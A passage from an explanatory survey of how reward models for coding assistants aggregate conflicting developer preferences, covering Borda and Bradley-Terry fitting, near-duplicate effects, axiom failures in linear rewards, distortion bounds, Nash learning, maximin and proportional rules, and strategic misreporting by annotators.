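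The argument for B is that every developer ranks it first or second, whereas 40 put A last. Halpern and colleagues say Borda rewards broadly acceptable outputs and penalises divisive ones. That may suit a default setting, since a company that can ship only one version may prefer one that nobody has to rewrite. Critics reply that Borda favours bland answers over distinctive ones. For code, that could mean an assistant that writes passable functions in a style few developers would choose.

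Which argument is stronger depends partly on how much the 40 developers dislike A, which the comparisons do not record (the next section covers strength of preference). If company policy forbids new libraries, A is useless to the 40, and the other 60 lose little by getting B. If the 40 only mildly prefer the standard library, the case for A is stronger.

Borda does not always protect minorities. When the sample has only two outputs, it follows the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants that learns mostly from high-income students, who would rather read about things other than a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need it.

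They also point out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, suppose 21 of the 60 developers who favour A falsely claim to prefer C to B. B's Borda score then drops from 0.7 to 0.595, and A wins. Developers accepting suggestions in an editor are unlikely to plan this, but a group promoting its own library might.

### Extra copies change the winner

The outputs in a training set usually come from a language model, which tends to repeat the same few solutions. Exact copies are easy to remove, but it is harder to find near-duplicates that differ only in superficial ways, such as variable names or the order in which options are set.

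With three such versions of A in the sample, each version has four alternatives. It ties with the other two versions and beats B and C by 60 to 40, so its Borda score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.55. B loses to each version of A by 60 to 40 and beats C unanimously, so it also scores 0.55, from (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1) / 4. With four versions, each version of A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.52, even though no developer's preferences have changed.

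Extra copies of B can put A ahead. With four versions of B and one each of A and C, A scores 0.60 and each version of B scores 0.58. This happens because B's lead depends on comparisons with C. B's chance of beating C is 0.4 higher than A's, but A's chance of beating any A or B in the sample is 0.1 higher than B's, counting a comparison between copies as a tie. One C therefore offsets four other outputs, so B leads only if C makes up more than a fifth of the sample.

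Halpern and colleagues describe a weighted version of the Bradley-Terry loss that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed to correct for this. It requires a measure of the distance between outputs. An output's weight is the share of the space of possible outputs that lies closer to it than to any other output in the sample. Training multiplies the loss on each comparison by the weights of both outputs and adds a small penalty on large scores. Four near-duplicates of A share roughly the weight that one version would have had, so B wins again. Procaccia and colleagues proved that, with this loss, adding a near-duplicate barely changes any existing score, and the duplicate gets nearly the same score as the output it resembles.

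The proof assumes that preferences change gradually with distance. This is doubtful for code if the distance measure compares text, because changing "<=" to "<" in a loop alters one character and may turn a correct program into a faulty one. A measure could instead compare behaviour, such as whether two programs give the same results on a set of tests. But answers A, B and C all download the file, so this measure would treat them as duplicates and miss everything the developers disagree about.

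The measure also determines C's weight. If C gets more than a fifth of the total weight, B wins, and otherwise A does. Halpern and colleagues note that, in general, using the weighted loss means deciding which outputs count as close instead of finding duplicates. For code, a reasonable measure would probably have to combine behaviour with structure and dependencies, and different reasonable combinations could produce different winners.

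### Majority labels lead to another rule

Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent alignment projects take the majority label for each pair before fitting the reward model. This looks like routine cleaning, but it changes the voting rule. After the majority vote, A beats B and C in 100 percent of comparisons instead of 60. Each output's Borda score is now the share of alternatives that it beats by majority, which is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. Ranking outputs by the number of majority contests they win is Copeland's rule, and it puts A first. (The fit needs the small penalty on squared scores here, since A now wins every comparison.)

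The result also depends on how many people label each pair. Suppose a new panel of three randomly chosen developers labels each comparison by majority vote. About 65 percent of panels will prefer A to B, so the labels favour A slightly more often than individual developers do. A's Borda score rises to 0.65 and B's falls to 0.68, so B still wins. With panels of five, A wins by 0.68 to 0.66. A team could therefore change the winner from B to A by hiring two more annotators per pair, which it might do only to reduce noise.

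Majority labels average out mistakes, but they also erase the preferences of any minority with different tastes or projects before training begins. They remove the information that a general preference model needs to predict a 60 percent preference, because a 51 to 49 split and a 99 to 1 split get the same label. Discarding contested pairs, as CodePrefBench did, loses this information too. In the example, it would leave only the pair B and C, so the model would learn nothing about A.

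### Missing comparisons and changing samples

Real data fall well short of the theorem's conditions because developers never compare every pair equally often. When some pairs are never compared, the choice of pairs can decide the winner. If developers compare A with B and A with C, but never B with C, the fitted scores put A first. If they compare A with C and B with C, but never A with B, the scores put B first, because B beats C by a wider margin than A does. The results differ because minimizing the loss matches predicted wins to actual wins only across the comparisons that someone made.

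Small numbers of comparisons add noise. If ten developers drawn from the population compare A with B, a majority will choose B about one time in six. Most preference pairs have far fewer than ten labels.

The set of outputs also changes, because it usually comes from the assistant in training. Suppose the assistant at first writes A, B and C equally often. C makes up a third of the sample, so the reward model puts B first. After some training, the assistant rarely writes anything as clumsy as C. If the team then collects new comparisons and C makes up only a tenth of the sample, a reward model fitted to them will put A first, even though the developers' preferences haven't changed. More generally, adding obviously bad outputs to a dataset favors answers that always beat them, like B, over more divisive answers, like A.

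The remaining condition is that each output's score can be adjusted freely without changing the others. A real reward model doesn't meet this condition, because it uses the same parameters to score all requests and outputs. Sharing parameters lets it score code that nobody has compared, but it also means that adjusting them to fit one pair better changes other scores.

### How a fitted reward can contradict everyone

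When each output's score can be set independently, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss always scores B above C if everyone prefers B to C. Anyone who prefers C to some third output also prefers B to it, so B has the higher Borda score. This guarantee can fail when outputs share parameters, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves for linear rewards. A linear reward describes each output by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and scores it by a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts only the weights. In practice, the features might come from a language model with its final layer removed.

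The following example adapts their construction to code, with brevity and good variable names as the two features. Of 100 developers, 60 like short code and care twice as much about names as about brevity. The other 40 like longer, more explicit code and don't care about names.

| Output | Brevity | Names |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 |

The 60 rank D over E over F, and the 40 rank them in reverse. Every pair therefore splits 60 to 40, and the best fit spaces the three scores evenly, about 0.27 apart. Moving from E to D changes only brevity, so the weight on brevity is about 0.27. Moving from F to E changes both brevity and names, but the weight on brevity already accounts for the whole difference in score, so the weight on names is zero.

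Now add output G, which is the same as F except that it is slightly longer and its names are better by an equally small amount. All 100 developers prefer G to F, 60 because of its names and 40 because of its length. But the fitted reward still rewards brevity and ignores names, so it scores G below F. (The full construction also adds a near-copy of D and E, which keeps the weights about the same as before.) The 60 developers' own weights would give a linear reward that ranks F and G correctly, but minimising the loss gives different weights because they fit the other comparisons better.

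Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. Where developers disagree, a large gap between scores in either direction increases the loss, because it contradicts some of their preferences. The disputed comparisons therefore limit how large the weights can be. Within that limit, the loss falls most when the weights suit comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features. The difference between F and G is tiny, so scoring G 0.003 below F instead of 0.003 above it adds only 0.003 to the loss for each comparison.

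Ge and colleagues proved that the same failure can occur with a wide class of convex losses, so replacing Bradley-Terry with another standard loss doesn't solve the problem. More flexible reward models can fail too. Hollender and Kraiczy constructed counterexamples for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on parameter size. Their polynomial counterexamples need more outputs as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers on fixed features can fail in the same way.

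These proofs show that failures are possible by using outputs chosen to cause one, so they don't show how often a reward model trained on ordinary data reverses a unanimous preference. They also assume fixed features, while most reward models adjust their features during training.

Many developers rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles instead of people. The five criteria in Themis (correctness, speed, memory use, security and readability) could serve as the voters. If the result carries over, a program that is better than another on all five could still get the lower score.

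### Protecting unanimous and majority preferences

One remedy is to keep the loss and change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that linear rewards respect unanimous preferences if at least two voters want different things, the comparisons cover all directions of difference between features evenly, and every difference has the same length. Rescaling the differences to equal length is easy, and it would make the comparison between F and G count as much as the one between D and E. But rescaling alone is not enough, and covering all directions evenly is much harder when a model has hundreds of features and may require new comparisons.

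Even this ideal dataset does not guarantee what Ge and colleagues call pairwise majority consistency. This property requires the fitted reward to agree with the majority on every pair whenever some linear reward can. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always desirable. With two groups of linear voters and every direction covered, it forces the reward to follow the larger group completely, and to switch as soon as the other group passes 50 percent. A team might prefer weights that shift gradually with the size of the groups.

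Ge and colleagues propose replacing the loss with a version of Copeland's rule that fills a ranking from the top. Each place goes to the output with the most majority wins among those that some linear reward could put there, given the places already filled and with every unanimous pair in the agreed order. The condition on unanimous pairs has to be explicit, because they also proved that a linear rule that uses only the majority winner of each pair must sometimes reverse a unanimous pair. The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts an output first if a majority of people rank it first, and keeps a winning output first if somebody moves it up their ranking.

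The rule requires the majority's choice on every pair and a list of which pairs are unanimous, although a team could estimate both from a sample. It also assumes that a linear reward could reproduce each person's ranking, which can fail in simple cases. Suppose the only feature is the amount of commenting, with values 0, 1 and 2, and a developer likes moderate commenting best, heavy next and none least. A linear reward rises or falls steadily with the amount of commenting, so it can never put the middle value first.

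*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an exact test for such cases. For each required preference, the test subtracts the features of the worse output from those of the better one. A linear reward can satisfy all the requirements unless these differences can be added up to zero using nonnegative weights that are not all zero. In the commenting example, moderate minus heavy is −1 and heavy minus none is 2, so twice the first plus the second is zero. Because the reward is linear, the same sum of the score differences must also be zero. But both score differences have to be positive, so no linear reward can meet both requirements.

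When the test fails, Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to each output's linear score and look for the smallest total correction that meets the requirements. Unanimous preferences then always hold, and majority preferences hold unless they form a cycle (see the next section). But only outputs in the dataset have corrections, so new code gets only the linear score. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear score for each comparison it gets wrong or decides by too small a margin.

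They tested this version on rankings from an experiment with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, in which people in groups of five each ranked four statements about a question they were discussing. The table shows how often the linear part of each reward reversed a preference, averaged over samples of 500 questions.

| Preferences reversed | Linear Bradley-Terry | Nasipuri and colleagues |
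|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The Bradley-Terry column gives a rough idea of how common the failures are outside specially built examples. Ordinary fitting reversed about one in 45 unanimous preferences and more than a fifth of the other majority preferences. The comparison between the methods is less informative because it counts reversals among the same preferences that the new method was designed to satisfy, so it does not show which reward would better predict choices between new statements. The statements were answers to discussion questions, and the features came from a general-purpose text model that stayed fixed during training. A reward model that learns its own features from code could reverse unanimous preferences more or less often.

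## Taking account of strength of preference, cycles and minorities

In the download example, a pooled reward model ranks answer B first even though 60 of the 100 developers prefer A. Whether that is a mistake depends on how strongly the developers hold their preferences, which their comparisons don't record. If the model follows the majority instead, majority preferences can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), and the same minority can lose on every request. Each available remedy requires asking more questions, making an assumption about how people choose, or having the assistant answer the same request in different ways.

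### Two populations that make the same choices

The 60 developers rank A, which uses an outside library, over B and then C. The other 40 rank B over C over A. The table shows two cases that fit these rankings, with each developer's benefit from A, B and C scored from 0 to 1. In the policy case, the 40 work under a rule against new libraries, so A is useless to them, while the 60 find B nearly as good as A. In the features case, the 60 need something that only the library does, such as resuming a broken download, and the 40 would be happy with any of the three.

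| | Benefit to each of the 60 | Benefit to each of the 40 | Welfare of A | Welfare of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy case | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Features case | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 1, 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

Welfare is the average benefit over all 100 developers. B is much better in the policy case and A in the features case. But if developers always choose the answer they prefer, every comparison has the same result in both cases, so more comparisons will never show which case is real. Halpern and colleagues show that the problem remains when choices are noisy, even with only two outputs, unless the chance of choosing an output rises linearly with the difference in benefit.

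Averaging these numbers also assumes that a benefit of 0.5 means the same for any two developers, which their choices between outputs can't confirm. Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 is a convention that stops any one developer from counting for much more than another.

### How much welfare a rule can lose

A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare the rule delivers. Always writing A loses a factor of 0.94/0.60, or about 1.6, in the policy case, and always writing B loses a factor of about 2.1 in the features case. Other numbers that fit the same rankings give far larger losses. If the 60 get almost nothing from any answer, while the 40 get 1 from B and nothing from A, then A's welfare is close to zero and B's is about 0.4. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), no deterministic rule has bounded distortion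 without assumptions about utilities (the benefits to each person). With many voters, the best randomized rule then picks an output at random, so the votes have no effect.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get more useful bounds by assuming that people choose less consistently when they care less. Each person $i$ has utilities $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own:

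$$P_i(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(x)-u_i(y))\big)$$

The number $\eta$ sets how consistently people choose the output that benefits them more. (Gölz and colleagues call it $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the drift penalty.) With $\eta = 5$, a developer who gets 0.1 more benefit from one output chooses it 62 percent of the time, and one who gets 1 more chooses it 99.3 percent of the time.

Under this assumption, the policy and features cases no longer produce the same data. With $\eta = 5$, B would win 62 percent of its comparisons with A in the policy case, because the 60 would often choose B and the 40 almost always would. In the features case, A would win 74 percent. A pooled reward model would rank the better answer first in both cases.

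The assumption is doubtful for some coding preferences. A developer may choose single quotes over double quotes every time, out of habit, and lose almost nothing when the assistant uses double quotes. Measuring the strength of that preference by its consistency would greatly overstate how much the developer cares.

Even if the assumption holds, some information is lost. Suppose 20 developers get a benefit of 1 from one answer and 0 from all the others, while the other 80 get 0 from that answer and 0.1 from each of the rest. With $\eta = 5$, the 20 choose the special answer 99.3 percent of the time and the 80 choose it 38 percent of the time, so it wins half its comparisons. All other pairs also split evenly. The special answer has a welfare of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but nothing in the data shows which answer is special. If there are many answers, any rule will probably pick one of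 the others, with welfare lower by a factor of about 2.5.

Gölz and colleagues use a population of this kind to prove that, with one comparison per person and many possible outputs, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

This holds even with unlimited data. If the assistant can move freely from its starting model, the distortion of a pooled reward model is at most the square of this number. For large $\eta$, the distortion is at least about $\eta$, which is twice the best possible guarantee. The table shows values from these formulas.

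| $\eta$ | Chance of choosing an output worth 0.1 more | Lower limit for any rule | Upper limit for a pooled reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

These results concern a single request and an assistant that can learn any mixture of outputs. They also assume that data collectors draw the two outputs in each pair independently.

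The pooled model can do much worse when a drift penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting model, with distortion that grows exponentially in $\eta$. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three outputs, one of which appears in most comparisons although the starting model almost never writes it. The fit depends mostly on comparisons with that output and ranks the other two in the wrong order, but the assistant can realistically write only those two. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared outputs come from the starting model itself. In the title of a follow-up paper, Oko and colleagues, including Haghtalab, describe RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

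### Why strong preferences count for too little

The pooled model can also be wrong with just two options, as in this example adapted from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025). Suppose a coding assistant could add a line of logging to every function. Seventy percent of developers like this slightly, with a utility of 1 compared with 0 for no logging, and choose it 73 percent of the time. The other 30 percent strongly object because the logs might expose customer data, and almost never choose it. If their utility is −10, the average is −2.3, but logging still wins 51 percent of comparisons. Lowering the objectors' utility further barely changes that share, because they already reject logging nearly every time.

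Aouad and colleagues propose a loss that depends only on whether the scores rank each pair as the person did. With enough data, this fits the majority's choice on each pair and ignores the size of the majority. They prove that the resulting order matches average utility when disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for everyone who likes an output more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. In a simulation that did not assume symmetry, using artificial personas based on real people, the reward disagreed with the population's average preference on 8 percent of pairs, down from 12 percent.

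The logging example is not symmetric, because a few people object far more strongly than the rest approve, so the new loss would still favour logging. The symmetry assumption is most doubtful where one group faces a hard constraint, such as a ban on certain libraries, and everyone else has only a mild preference.

### Asking for more than one choice

Asking each developer to make two similar comparisons instead of one makes it possible to distinguish a team that is indifferent from one that is divided. Suppose a team's choices split evenly between short and documented code. If nobody had a preference, about a quarter of the developers would choose the short version both times, compared with half if each side had a firm preference. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences, given some conditions on how utilities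 depend on an output's features.

The training method has to keep track of which comparisons came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues showed that their lower limit still applies to pooled reward models when each person makes several comparisons, because these models ignore who made each one.

Asking developers for the best of three outputs can also show how their preferences are linked. Suppose half of one team prefers a short version to a medium one, and the medium one to a heavily documented one, while the other half has the reverse order. In a second team, all six possible orders are equally common. Both teams split 50 to 50 on every pair. But when shown all three versions, nobody in the first team picks the medium one, whereas a third of the second team does. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in a standard statistical model of choice, pairwise comparisons alone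 give no information about whether people who like one output also tend to like another.

If developers always chose the output they preferred, none of these questions would distinguish the policy case from the features case, because each developer's ranking is the same in both. Measuring strength of preference requires either noisy choices or another signal. If choices are noisy, asking one developer to judge the same pair many times shows how often each output wins, and so how large the difference in utility is. But *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that even a platform with many comparisons may struggle to get repeated ones from any one user.

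People tend to choose faster when the difference between options is large, so response time can also indicate strength of preference. For code, the time also depends on the programs' length and readability, so a model would have to correct for both. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains a reward model on comparisons ranked by strength of preference, and requires stronger preferences to have larger score gaps. Like Bradley-Terry, this method can't compare strengths across kinds of request unless similar comparisons connect them.

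A team could also ask developers directly how strong their preferences are, as Mokhova and colleagues did with their six-point scale, but people use such scales differently. Answers to a more concrete question, such as whether the developer would rewrite the code before merging it, might be easier to compare between people. In the policy case, all 40 developers would answer yes for A.

### When majorities run in a circle

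Three answers to a request, X, Y and Z, may differ in speed, readability and memory use. X is the fastest, followed by Y and then Z. Y is the most readable, followed by Z and then X. Z uses the least memory, followed by X and then Y. If a third of developers judge by each criterion, two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. This is a Condorcet cycle, and there is no Condorcet winner even though every developer has a consistent ranking.

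A pooled reward model gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair, although the real splits are 67 to 33. A small error in the data would break the tie, and training with a weak drift penalty would then make the language model strongly favor whichever answer scored highest.

A maximal lottery avoids choosing a single winner. Let $M(y,z)$ be the share of developers who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the share who prefer $z$ to $y$. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution $p$ over outputs such that, for every other distribution $q$,

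$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p,\; z \sim q}\,[M(y,z)] \ge 0$$

No other distribution beats the lottery on average. With three equal groups, each answer gets a probability of one third. If instead 40 percent of developers judge by speed, 35 percent by readability and 25 percent by memory, the cycle remains, but the lottery gives 50 percent to X, 20 percent to Y and 30 percent to Z. These probabilities differ from the group sizes because they depend on the sizes of the majorities. Y has the largest win, by 75 to 25 over Z, and X gets the highest probability because it is the only answer that beats Y.

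When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. The lottery also partly solves the near-duplicate problem, since exact copies of an answer only split its probability. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can still change the lottery, however similar they are.

### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains an assistant towards a maximal lottery. It uses a preference model that reads two outputs together, as CodeFavor's does. The training target is the assistant that does best against its strongest possible opponent:

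$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a developer prefers an output of $\pi$ to an output of $\pi'$. In practice, a drift penalty applies to both $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Nobody can list every program an assistant might write, so training uses self-play. The current assistant and an opponent built from versions of it answer the same requests, the preference model compares the answers, and training makes answers like the winning ones more likely.

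Self-play can also cycle. An assistant trained only to beat its latest version would move from X to Z, then to Y, and back to X. Averaging over many versions can prevent this, and so can the drift penalty, which leaves exactly one equilibrium.

Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning has the lowest distortion any rule can guarantee from one comparison per person. It also keeps this guarantee under any drift limit, relative to the best assistant within the same limit. The proof compares two slopes of the logistic curve: its slope at zero, $L = 1/4$, and its average slope between 0 and $\eta$, $\ell = (\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$. The curve flattens as it rises, so for any two assistants with welfare $W(\pi)$ and $W(\pi')$,

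$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,\big(L\,W(\pi) - \ell\,W(\pi')\big)$$

The Nash assistant wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including the one with the highest welfare. The left side is then at least zero, so that opponent's welfare is at most $L/\ell$ times the Nash assistant's. No rule can guarantee a smaller ratio.

In the 60/40 example, A is the Condorcet winner, so Nash learning without a drift penalty always produces A, even in the policy case, where B has a welfare of 0.94 and A has 0.60. The guarantee allows this because it only limits how much welfare the rule can lose. That limit grows with $\eta$, and there is no limit for developers who always choose their favourite, because they correspond to an infinite $\eta$. If their choices were noisy with $\eta = 5$, B would beat A in the policy case and Nash learning would produce B.

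The guarantee covers average welfare but not the welfare of particular groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured how groups fared using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, trained several methods on the comparisons, and used other people's ratings to measure welfare. For each of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, they divided the group's welfare under its best fixed lottery by its welfare under each method. In a second test, they used ratings from a language model that judged six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" in the role of different people. The table shows the average ratio for the worst-served group.

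| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Brodkey and colleagues' method, which uses group membership | 1.08 | 1.07 |

In the coffee example, Nash learning raised average welfare compared with random choice but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-served group would have done better with a random coffee. This did not happen with the answers about the sky, where random choice often produced one of two wrong answers. Brodkey and colleagues did not train a language model, since every method only had to choose among four or six fixed options. A coding assistant has a much larger set of possible outputs, and its preference model will make mistakes.

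The method learns one assistant that performs nearly as well for each group as any fixed lottery allows, including for people who belong to several groups. It requires data on which groups each user belongs to, and it needs many comparisons to be accurate for small groups. If a group contains 5 percent of the developers, a team needs about 20 times as many comparisons in total to get the same accuracy for that group as for the whole population.

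### Protecting the group that does worst

An alternative is to make the worst-off group the target of training. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, is an early version of this idea for language models. With a reward $r_g$ for each group $g$, and leaving out the drift penalty, its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r_g(y)]$$

In the policy case, a maximin assistant would write B about 91 percent of the time and A the rest, which gives both groups a benefit of about 0.91. This is close to the welfare-maximizing choice, but a small group can make the maximin choice very different from the welfare-maximizing one. Suppose 98 developers get a benefit of 1 from short code and 0.5 from documented code, and the other 2 get 0.4 and 0.6. The maximin assistant writes documented code 86 percent of the time. This raises the benefit of the 2 from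 0.4 to 0.57 and lowers that of the 98 from 1 to 0.57.

To use the method, a team also needs to know the groups or infer them from people's choices, and it needs rewards that are comparable between groups. Bradley-Terry doesn't provide such rewards because it doesn't fix each group's zero point, and moving that point can change which group looks worst off. A team could instead measure each group against the best that group could get, as Brodkey and colleagues do, but that is another choice about what fairness means.

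A less extreme objective is to maximize the product of people's utilities. Halpern and colleagues compare an output that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both have the same average utility, but the first has a higher product because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. This objective also depends on information that one comparison per person does not provide.

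### Giving each group its share

Proportional methods try to give each opinion influence in proportion to its support. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider a near-tie between two outputs. Without a drift penalty, a pooled reward model and Nash learning both lead the assistant to write the more popular output every time, even if its lead is tiny. A slight change in the data can then switch the assistant completely to the other output.

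They call the share of people who rank output $y_k$ first $w_k$, and require that

$$\frac{\pi(y_k)}{w_k} \ge \alpha$$

for every output that is somebody's favourite, where $\alpha$ is above zero and may depend on the population. With $\alpha = 1$, the assistant writes each output exactly as often as people rank it first. It could do this by picking a developer at random for each request and writing that person's favourite, a rule known as random dictatorship.

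Comparisons do not always reveal the shares. The team split between short and heavily documented code has the same pairwise results as a team in which all six orders are equally common, even though the medium version is nobody's favourite in the first team and the favourite of a third of the second. Kim and colleagues therefore look for all the sets of shares that fit the comparisons, and choose an assistant close to them.

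In the 60/40 example, the comparisons determine what share of people rank each output first. Everyone who ranks an output first also prefers it to each alternative, so that share can't exceed the output's lowest win rate. These limits are 60 percent for A, 40 percent for B and zero for C. They add up to exactly 100 percent, so each share must equal its limit. In the cycle with groups of 40, 35 and 25 percent, the same reasoning recovers the group sizes, whereas the maximal lottery gave 50, 20 and 30 percent.

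| The assistant writes | Welfare in the policy case | Welfare in the features case |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Always B | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| A 60% and B 40% of the time | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The proportional assistant is never the best of the three, but it avoids the worst result in both cases, which is useful when nobody knows which case is real. However, it gives fewer developers their favourite answer, an average of 52 percent per request (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60 percent for an assistant that always writes A. Kim and colleagues include a setting that moves the assistant gradually from proportional answers towards the Condorcet winner, and they tested their method on recommendation tasks and language models. Their notion of proportionality considers only first choices, so it does not require the assistant ever to write a compromise that everyone ranks second.

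### One codebase needs one style

Randomized answers suit team software projects poorly because they make the code inconsistent. If an assistant chose A with 60 percent probability and B with 40 percent, independently for each of ten similar requests, it would have only a 0.6 percent chance of using the same approach every time. The project would almost certainly end up with two ways of downloading files, and maintainers would have to understand both. Even developers who liked one approach might prefer a codebase that used the other throughout to one that mixed them.

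The assistant could instead choose at random once for each project and then keep to that choice. About 60 percent of new projects would use A and 40 percent B, so the output would be proportional overall and consistent within each project. But the assistant would still be ignoring who works on the project. A team that can't add libraries would have a 60 percent chance of getting A for everything. Asking the team or reading its existing code and rules is better when possible, and the assistant would then choose at random only for new projects that contain no clues.

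A single style can also reflect minority views proportionally if different groups decide different rules. Suppose a team has to settle ten rules, on matters such as comments, naming and function length, and 40 percent of its members disagree with the rest on all ten. If each rule were decided by majority vote, the minority would lose all ten. A proportional agreement could give it the four rules it cares about most, and everyone would still write code in the same style. Choosing those four requires knowing how strongly members feel about each rule.

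Proportionality also makes sense only among acceptable answers, which rules out code open to SQL injection however many developers prefer it.

### What exaggeration can gain

Methods that measure strength of preference give developers a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a team asks for ratings from 0 to 1 and trains the assistant to write the answer with the highest average. In the policy case, honest ratings give B 0.94 and A 0.60. If 38 of the 60 who prefer A rate B at 0 instead of 0.9, B's average falls just below 0.60 and A wins. Each of the 60 then gains only 0.1, while the other 40 lose 1 each.

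Developers can exaggerate in comparisons as well. If the training method treats consistency as a sign of strong preference, a developer can appear to have a strong preference by always choosing the answer they slightly prefer. In the policy case, with honest, noisy choices and $\eta = 5$, B wins 62 percent of its comparisons with A. If the 60 choose A every time, A wins about 60 percent. This kind of exaggeration would be hard to detect, or even to call dishonest, because it doesn't require anyone to choose an answer they like less.

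An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe a standard measure of this incentive, called regret. It is the most that a participant could gain by misreporting while everyone else's report stays the same:

$$\text{regret}_i = \max_{\text{false report}} u_i(\text{result of false report}) - u_i(\text{result of true report})$$

For one developer among thousands, regret is close to zero because a single report almost never changes the result, but coordinated groups have more to gain.

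Such a group may not need to misreport if it can supply more data. A test in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) has two parties with different utilities for three options, and one party provides twice as many comparisons as the other. If both parties had equal weight, the
favourite of the party with fewer comparisons would beat its main rival in about 51 percent of choices. Pooling all the comparisons cuts this to about 44 percent, so the rival wins. Weighting the parties equally would fix this, unless one party can pose as several.

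Some rules remove the incentive to misreport, but they have serious drawbacks. With two options, majority voting removes it, since voting for the option one likes less can never help. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that with three or more possible winners, a deterministic rule that never rewards misreporting must let one person decide everything. Random dictatorship also removes the incentive, because a developer's report matters only if the rule picks that developer, but it ignores compromises. Suppose everyone in the divided team gets a benefit of 1 from their favourite, 0.9 from the medium version and 0 from the remaining one. Random dictatorship never chooses the medium version and gives a welfare of 0.5, while the medium version would give 0.9.

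Kim and colleagues accept some misreporting but limit what it can achieve. If the people who rank $y_k$ first change their reports in any way, the probability of $y_k$ can be at most

$$\gamma_1 w_k + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 > 0,\quad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1$$

Therefore, no group smaller than the whole population can make the assistant write that group's favourite response every time. With $\gamma_1 = 1$, the assistant writes it at most as often as the group's true share of the population. Pooled reward models and Nash learning set no such limit, since a majority of 51 percent can get its favourite every time even when it reports its preferences honestly.

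Training can also penalize regret directly, as researchers have done for auctions. An and Du warn that the training procedure has to search for profitable misreports and may miss the best ones, so a rule can seem safe during training but fail against someone who searches harder.

Behaviour is harder to fake than a rating. A developer who tried to influence the assistant by accepting unwanted suggestions would have to delete each one, and few people would do that hundreds of times. An automated account has no work to interrupt, so for a company that learns from accepted suggestions, fake users are a bigger risk than real users who exaggerate.

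## Pluralistic alignment research outside programming

The rules in the last section combine preferences already collected. Pluralistic alignment means training or designing AI systems to reflect differing human views instead of one averaged view. Researchers in this field also study how to collect feedback that reveals disagreement and what an assistant should do about it. Most of their work concerns politics, culture and personal values, where no test can show that an answer is right. Some of it applies to code almost unchanged, but other parts fit badly.

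### Three ways to respond to disagreement

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton pluralistic model, named after the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable (the Overton window), presents all the reasonable answers to a request. A steerable model answers faithfully from a specified viewpoint. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

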